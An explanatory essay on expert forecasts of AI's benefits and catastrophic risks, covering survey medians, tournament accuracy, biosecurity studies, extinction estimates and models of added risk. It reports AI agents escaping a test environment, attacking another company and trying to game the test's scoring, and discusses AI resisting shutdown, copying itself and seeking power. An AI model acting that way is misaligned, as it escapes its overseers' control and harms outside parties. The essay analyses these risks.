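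Getting treatments to people may be the hardest problem. Effective drugs for tuberculosis, HIV and malaria have existed for decades, yet these diseases still kill millions. Many LEAP forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main way to reduce those deaths soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep them high. Amodei argues that people generally do get new medicines once they exist. His best reply to concerns about access is that some inventions depend less on health systems. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be easier to deliver than repeated treatment, and genetically altering mosquitoes might not require reaching patients.

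To see how much these delays matter, suppose a new drug would prevent a million deaths a year once everyone who needs it has it, and that access grows steadily from the day of approval. The 10.5-year figure is the historical average, the one-year figure is Amodei's, and the rest of the example is invented.

| Trials and approval | Time to reach everyone | Deaths prevented within 25 years of the first trial |
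|---|---|---|
| 10.5 years | 20 years | 5.3 million |
| 10.5 years | 5 years | 12 million |
| 1 year | 20 years | 14 million |
| 1 year | 5 years | 21.5 million |

Even if trials took only a year, 7.5 million people would die because of slow access. Discovering the drug five years sooner, without shortening trials or speeding up access, would raise the number of lives saved from 5.3 million to 9.5 million. Either faster trials or faster access would save more.

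### Conditional forecasts and the effect of AI

The forecast of 95 years is conditional on rapid AI progress. An unconditional forecast averages over all the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate 47% and slow 39%. With these probabilities, and an invented life expectancy of 88 for the moderate scenario, the average for 2100 would be about 88 years. If rapid progress had a 50% chance and the other two scenarios 25% each, the average would be about 91.

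The higher weight may be closer to the truth, because LEAP's experts have underestimated how fast AI is improving. In Wave 8, they expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. By 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to expect rapid progress, but not to expect it to improve health more than the experts forecast.

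Neither kind of forecast isolates the effect of AI. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and the median expert in Wave 8 gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100. The slow-progress world therefore probably gets advanced AI too, only later. So the ten-year gap in life expectancy is mostly an estimate of the benefit of getting advanced AI earlier rather than later, and the gap between having advanced AI and never having it could be much larger. The fast-progress world might also differ in other ways, such as being more peaceful or investing more in science, and AI wouldn't be the cause of all those differences.

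Medians also barely reflect unlikely disasters, which LEAP covered separately in Wave 9. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on that wave. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise life expectancy to about 95. The expert's median forecast would still be close to 95. But if extinction counts as a life expectancy of zero, the average would be 85.5, almost exactly what the panel expects from slow progress.

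## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

The LEAP panel that forecast longer lives and faster growth has also forecast disasters. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, members estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for experts' forecasts of a catastrophe that AI causes directly:

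| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk by 2100. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, those eight points would mean about 66 million expected deaths, slightly more than occur worldwide in a year. But as with the life expectancy forecasts, the slow scenario probably includes advanced AI too, so the eight points don't measure the full risk that advanced AI adds.

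In the rapid scenario, the forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. Unlike some employees of AI companies, the experts therefore don't expect most of the danger to come in the next few years.

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of each forecaster's total risk. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress, which would put the total risk in the slow scenario at about 7%. That leaves roughly 5% for causes other than AI in both scenarios, so experts don't seem to expect faster AI progress to prevent many pandemics or nuclear wars. This inference is rough because subtracting medians isn't exact, and some forecasters thought AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe.

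Forecasters think a smaller disaster is much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts see a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by then. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

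Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median forecast was a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because the company had already released the models, but it shows that governments can act quickly.

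AI could also cause serious harm other than deaths. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the main source of such forecasts before LEAP, including those the Lancet Commission used. The institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on risks from AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources. They made forecasts on their own, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for good arguments.

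Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for them. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for predicting each other's opinions rather than what will actually happen.

Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports the forecasts for AI and biological risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the nuclear figures, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* gives the experts' totals. These are the medians for 2100:

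| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Biological catastrophe | 1.8% | Not reported |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from disease | 0.01% | Not reported |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe would have about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear one. A nuclear war would presumably leave survivors outside the bombed areas, while an AI system with a harmful goal could keep going after its first attack.

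The superforecasters' figures also give a rough baseline. If AI accounts for about two points of their 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, the chance without AI is about 7%. The experts' figures can't be used this way because their estimates for AI and nuclear war alone add up to their total of 20%, which leaves nothing for pandemics. This mismatch probably arose because different experts answered different questions.

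Participants who thought the risk was low argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also argued that people would fight back and that AI could improve security as well as weaken it. Those who thought the risk was higher answered that there are many possible ways to cause a catastrophe and an AI might have to succeed only once. They added that an AI could cause one without hating anyone, for example by acting to avoid being shut down or by using up resources that people need to survive.

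After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The median rose from 0.2% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among experts. But the original question covered only extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up didn't specify a cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some or all of the increase could come from the change in the question.

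When experts and superforecasters divided an extra $10,000 between different catastrophic risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. A person can think that a risk is small and also that too few people are working on it.

### How accurate the tournament has been so far

The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI experts had given 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%.

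Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger too. Someone can be wrong about how fast AI will learn mathematics and right that people will keep control of it, or the reverse. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on their own subjects were about equally accurate. Judged person by person, neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The more accurate participants did not have noticeably different views on the long-run risks from the less accurate ones.

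The error does weaken one reason for a low estimate. Some participants doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to do much harm this century, and that doubt is much harder to justify now. Participants whose estimates were low for other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, have less cause to change them.

### AI and human-caused epidemics

Most forecasts of catastrophe give a total risk without showing how much of it AI adds. A 2025 study by the institute comes closer to measuring the added risk because the same people estimated the danger with and without a gain in AI's abilities. People who are pessimistic about everything will give high estimates in both cases, so comparing the two cancels out part of their bias.

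The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters. They estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people.

| Situation | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
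|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical knowledge | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts do work that normally takes training | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The virology test result raises the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points. If that increase lasted ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 3% to 14%. The safeguards in the last row would remove almost 90% of the added risk in that scenario. Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and make the models' restrictions harder to get around, and governments would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Keeping leading models proprietary is difficult because some companies release models that anyone can download.

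Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the study implies that the risk is now close to 1.5% a year.

A later experiment suggests that this would be a mistake. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would succeed, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least.

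After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.) They said they would raise the estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

Forecasters expected AI to pass the test later than it did, and they assumed too readily that it would help beginners in practice. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Before the results came out, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

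### The MIT study and its broader threshold

A much larger estimate, from a survey of experts, received wide attention in 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts late in 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

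Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, though each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be.

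In these expert forecasts, harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that experts had to choose the highest severity level that any type of harm reached. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic, so the forecasts aren't estimates of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless reported a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people.

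LEAP's forecasts suggest how to interpret the MIT figures. The LEAP experts' forecasts implied a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, which is similar to many of the MIT figures. They gave at most a 1% chance, even with rapid progress, of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. The two groups may not disagree much, because they were mostly judging different kinds of event.

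The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

### Higher estimates from AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18%, because some researchers gave very high numbers. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

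This question includes futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them, so the 10% isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction. The question also had no deadline, while the tournament's forecasts covered only the period up to 2100.

Several well-known people have given estimates at least as high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the estimates below from Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving gave theirs. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports Roman Yampolskiy's estimate.

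| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | Human extinction |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |

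Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, says that any number is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Hubinger's estimate works out to at least 1% a year. LEAP's experts put the risk at about 0.2% a year, even if AI progresses rapidly, and their estimate is for a catastrophe that might leave 90% of people alive. Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"* reports that Hubinger thinks the immediate risk from current models is low. The worry is that AI will soon start improving itself and become far more capable than people.

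Some warnings have since become more urgent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. By November, having joined OpenAI's board, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier, because even most people who worry about extinction expect the worst dangers to be a few years away.

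The alarm is partly due to a November report by METR, which found that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

People inside the companies know things that other forecasters don't, including what unreleased systems can do, but they may also have reasons to exaggerate. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports a suspicion that the big companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger and said that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. According to Hubinger's post, the company also still had no plan for controlling superintelligence,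 a disclosure unlikely to attract investors before a share sale.

More importantly, the interviewees aren't a random sample. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that people on safety teams are overrepresented. Staff who think the risk is tiny also have less reason to give an interview about it.

### Why informed people disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it calls an adversarial collaboration to try to find out why people who had studied the risk of AI catastrophe still disagreed about it. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, fell from 25%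 to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their forecasts show the views of two opposing groups, not of experts in general. The institute recruited the concerned participants through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and concerned participants spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed about how soon AI would become powerful, with both groups giving about a 90% chance that it would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100.

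The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date for this was 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction less often than the concerned group expected, that killing everyone would remain hard even for a very advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

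The disagreement reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Sceptics also put little trust in arguments with many steps, which is reasonable because long arguments about the future usually fail somewhere. But a sceptical forecast also needs several things to be true, such as that people will notice the danger in time and be able to stop a system more capable than they are.

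The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. The sceptics expected most of the danger to come later, when people would have had more time to prepare.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to such a question would close only about 5% of the gap, on average. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would.

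In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. This is good evidence that AI systems can break out of their limits to pursue a goal nobody intended, but weaker evidence about extinction, because cheating on a test doesn't require an AI to defeat people who are trying to stop it.

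### Are the respondents unusually worried?

People who think AI might kill everyone have more reason to spend time answering questions about it, so they may be overrepresented in these forecasts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey replied.

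Selection bias could inflate the results a lot, but the risk could still be more than negligible after correcting for it. If the 90% who didn't reply to AI Impacts would have given an average of only 1%, the average for everyone would be about 2.7% instead of 18%. Selection can also lower the results. AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

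LEAP seems less affected, since correcting for ties to effective altruism barely changed its early results. Still, its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% even assuming rapid progress, while the tournament's AI experts put it at 12% without that assumption. AI improved enormously between the two surveys, so one would expect LEAP's later figure to be higher. The most likely reason it is lower is that the institute asked a different group of people.

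### Can anyone check these forecasts?

Researchers can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days with a 10% forecast. They can't test forecasts of human extinction this way. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that such claims can't be proved or disproved. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, wants a chain of physical evidence before governments act on them. Xing points out that making a biological weapon involves many delicate steps that would remain even with a clever design.

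Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the details don't matter, because a system much smarter than people would find methods nobody has thought of. He may be right, but his answer makes the claim harder to test, since no obstacle a critic identifies could count against it.

Waiting a few years won't do much to show which forecasts of AI catastrophe are right. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.01%, and experts put it at 0.35%. If none happens, both groups will have given that outcome a chance of more than 99.6%, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should still think so, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Only forecasts of a high risk in the near future, like Christiano's in November, can be meaningfully tested soon.

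Researchers can instead look for indirect signs of good judgement. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, with medians of 1.8% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. But that group included only five experts, and the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. According to another comment on the announcement, some forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates than the average superforecaster.

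The forecasts still have some value, because governments have to decide how much to spend on safety even if no one can measure the risk, and ignoring the risk would amount to assuming it is zero. But the lack of a track record is a good reason to use a wide range of probabilities and to distrust any conclusion that depends on whether the true figure is 2% or 10%.

### How much the wording matters

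The institute also asked members of the public how likely extinction was. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions of the question may also have come with different examples of unlikely events, which could account for some of the difference.

An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be enough to lower a forecast from 3% to less than 0.01%.

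AI Impacts found that wording also had a large effect on researchers' forecasts. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close.

This problem has less effect on the ratio between one person's answers. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, and the epidemic experts thought passing the virology test would also multiply the risk by five. If the percentage format made everyone's answers ten times too high, both ratios would stay the same, but the added risk in percentage points and the expected deaths would still be ten times too high.

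## How the assumptions change the size of the added risk

A forecast that AI has a 2% or 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 is not yet an estimate of added risk. Getting from one to the other takes six assumptions:

1. Whether advanced AI arrives, and when.
2. How likely a catastrophe is if it does.
3. How many people the catastrophe kills, and when.
4. How long those people would otherwise have lived.
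5. How AI changes other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics.
6. How large AI's benefits are and how fast they reach people.

Most forecasts average over futures with and without advanced AI, but the added risk depends on the chance of catastrophe in a world that has it. If a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance overall and advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving, the risk in a world with advanced AI is 2.5%. If the forecaster thinks advanced AI has only a 50% chance of arriving, that risk is 4%.

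### Adding risks that overlap

Call the chance of a catastrophe without advanced AI b, and AI's own risk a. AI also multiplies the other risks by k, which is below 1 if AI makes the world safer in other ways and above 1 if it makes those dangers worse. If AI's own risk and the other risks are independent, the chance of escaping both is (1 − a)(1 − kb). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

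1 − (1 − a)(1 − kb) = a + kb − akb.

Subtracting the baseline b gives

added risk = a + (k − 1)b − akb.

The middle term is the change in the other risks. The last term corrects for futures in which both kinds of catastrophe would happen, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice.

The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament implied a baseline of about 7% by 2100 from risks other than AI. Suppose AI cuts those risks by a fifth, so k = 0.8. With the superforecasters' 2% for AI, the added risk is 2 − 1.4 − 0.1, or about 0.5 percentage points. With the AI experts' 12%, it is 12 − 1.4 − 0.7, or about 9.9 points. The sixfold difference between their estimates of AI's own risk therefore produces a roughly twentyfold difference in added risk.

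| k | Added risk if a = 2% | Added risk if a = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 points | 8.1 points |
| 0.8 | 0.5 points | 9.9 points |
| 1 | 1.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 1.5 | 5.3 points | 14.2 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 17.3 points |

If the risk from AI itself (a) is 2%, AI lowers the total risk as long as it cuts the other risks by more than about 27%. If a is 12%, AI raises the total risk even if it removes all the other risks, because removing them would lower the total by only 7 percentage points.

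The multiplier k is an average over very different dangers. Hadshar splits the superforecasters' 1.8% for biological catastrophe into 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. Biosecurity experts expected capable AI to multiply the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic by five. If that multiplier applied to the 0.8%, it would add 3.2 percentage points to the baseline of 7% and raise k to about 1.46. With the safeguards they considered, the experts expected a multiplier of only about 1.3, which would make k about 1.04. These figures are rough because the experts were judging epidemics that kill 100,000 people rather than a tenth of humanity.

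An AI-assisted pandemic can count towards either a, as a catastrophe that AI causes, or k, as a pandemic that AI makes more likely, but not both.

The independence assumption matters less than k, but it also affects the result. A badly governed world might be more likely to have both a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe. With a = 2% and k = 0.8, the added risk could range from −1.4 points, if AI catastrophes happened only in futures that also had another catastrophe, to 0.6 points, if the two never happened together. With a = 12%, the range is 5 to 10.6 points. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that describe how risks vary together, as one way to model this, but warns that choosing the right one can be hard. Because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how the risks are related, reporting the whole range is safer.

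### When it happens and how many die

The arrival date of advanced AI affects k. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, and argues that a superintelligence with goals that suit humanity could remove most of the state risks.

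Suppose AI brings a one-off risk of 2% and then cuts the yearly risk from everything else by 40%. If it arrives in 2030, the other risks are lower for most of the century, so the added risk by 2100 is −0.7 percentage points. If it arrives halfway through the period, k is 0.8 and the added risk is 0.5 points. If it arrives in 2090, the added risk is 1.5 points.

This example seems to favour an early arrival only because it keeps AI's own risk at 2% whatever the date. McAleese guesses that each extra year of safety research would lower AI's risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50%. One year's share of a 7% baseline is only about 0.1 points. On those guesses, waiting reduces the total risk for as long as each year of research lowers AI's risk by more than the year of waiting adds.

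The size of the added risk also depends on the end date. Hadshar reports that, in the tournament's follow-up question about extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. A comparison that stops in 2100 therefore leaves out most of the extinction risk that superforecasters estimated through 2200.

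Expected deaths depend on how many people a catastrophe would kill as well as how likely it is. Insurers need to know both how often an event happens and how large the losses are, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that work on AI risk does too. An added risk of 9.9 percentage points means about 82 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of 8.3 billion people, and about 820 million if it kills everyone.

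AI might also replace milder catastrophes with worse ones, making extinction much more likely while barely changing the overall chance of a catastrophe. With a = 2% and k = 0.8, AI raises the chance of a catastrophe by only about 7% of its baseline. For extinction, the superforecasters gave 0.38% for AI and 1% for all causes, which leaves a baseline of about 0.62%. The same formula, again with k = 0.8, gives an added risk of about 0.25 percentage points, or 41% of the baseline.

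The years lost depend on when the catastrophe comes and whose lives are counted. A person with 40 years left would lose all 40 if extinction came today, 15 if it came in 25 years, and none if it came in 50. If only people alive now are counted, the expected loss from a 1% extinction risk therefore falls from 3.3 billion life-years if the danger is today to about 1.2 billion if it is 25 years away. The expected loss hardly shrinks with delay if everyone alive at the time is counted.

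### How many years of benefit would balance the risk

The sixth assumption brings in the other side of the comparison. If AI cut the yearly loss of 2.80 billion DALYs by 10%, it would save 280 million a year, and about 12 years of that benefit would equal the 3.3 billion life-years that a 1% added risk of extinction costs. In general,

years needed = (r × N × L) ÷ (c × D),

where r is the added risk of extinction, N is the population, L is the years lost per death, c is the cut in the burden of illness and early death, and D is that burden in DALYs per year. This table changes one input at a time:

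| Change to the example | Years of benefit needed |
|---|---|
| None (1% risk, 10% cut, 40 years per death) | 12 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Risk of 3% | 36 |
| Risk of 10% | 119 |
| Cut of 5% | 24 |
| Cut of 30% | 4 |
| 60 years lost per death | 18 |

These break-even times assume the full benefit from the start. If the benefit grew steadily over 20 years before reaching 10%, breaking even would take 22 years instead of 12. A late start matters most if the comparison has an end date. A 10% cut that began in 2035 and lasted until 2100 would balance an extinction risk of 5.5%. If it began in 2060, it would balance 3.4%, and if it began in 2085, only 1.3%.

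Life-years and DALYs are only roughly comparable. The last row of the table may give a fairer comparison than the first, because it is closer to the life table that DALYs use. The cut also has to be in addition to the progress that would happen without advanced AI.

A less obvious mismatch makes AI look better than it should. The benefits over several decades go partly to people who aren't born yet, but the 3.3 billion life-years include only people already alive. Extinction in 2035 would also prevent every later birth. With an average population of about 9.4 billion, the world would lose about 610 billion years of life between 2035 and 2100. One percent of that is 6.1 billion, which would take 22 years of benefit to offset. Counting people born after 2100 would raise the figure further, and there is no obvious cutoff date.

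### Which assumption matters most

Multiplying the first four assumptions together gives the expected loss from AI itself. The ranges below are mostly from the forecasts and figures already discussed:

| Assumption | Low | High | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives by 2100 | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| Share of humanity killed | 10% | 100% | 10 |
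| Years lost per death | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

The share of people an AI catastrophe would kill could in principle change the added risk more than any other assumption, but forecasters disagree about it much less than its possible range allows. The superforecasters' estimates imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' estimates imply 25%. If every other catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the average share killed would be 26% using the superforecasters' estimates and 33% using the experts'.

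The chance of catastrophe is therefore the assumption that affects the result most. A sixfold range is also narrow for this debate. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics'.

AI's effect on other risks (k) matters mainly to people who think AI's own risk (a) is low. Raising k from 0.8 to 1.5 makes the added risk about 11 times as large if a is 2%, but only 1.4 times as large if a is 12%. A 30% cut in DALYs gives six times the benefit of a 5% cut, and starting in 2035 instead of 2085 gives about four times the benefit by 2100. Someone who puts the added risk of extinction at 0.1% could be wrong about both the size of the cut and its start date and still conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk. For someone who puts it at 3%, the conclusion depends on those two assumptions.

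### Breaking the risk into steps

Since so much depends on AI's own risk, several researchers have tried to estimate it from smaller parts. The best-known attempt is by Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or strategy, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened:

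| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
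| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the steps gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting the estimate into steps makes an outdated input easier to spot. AI has advanced so quickly that 65% for the first step now looks too low. Raising it to 95% and keeping the other steps the same increases the total to 7.5%. But the other steps probably should change too, since Carlsmith's 40% for the third step partly reflects the hope that researchers would have 50 years to make AI safe.

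The chain also ends in a loss of power, so estimating added deaths from it takes a further assumption about how many people would die as a result. These outcomes are easily mixed up. Hadshar's comparison of forecasts, for example, lists Carlsmith's 14%, the product of the first four steps, beside forecasts of an event that kills over a tenth of humanity. The fourth step requires only a trillion dollars of damage, and according to Carlsmith, COVID-19 cost the United States about 16 times that.

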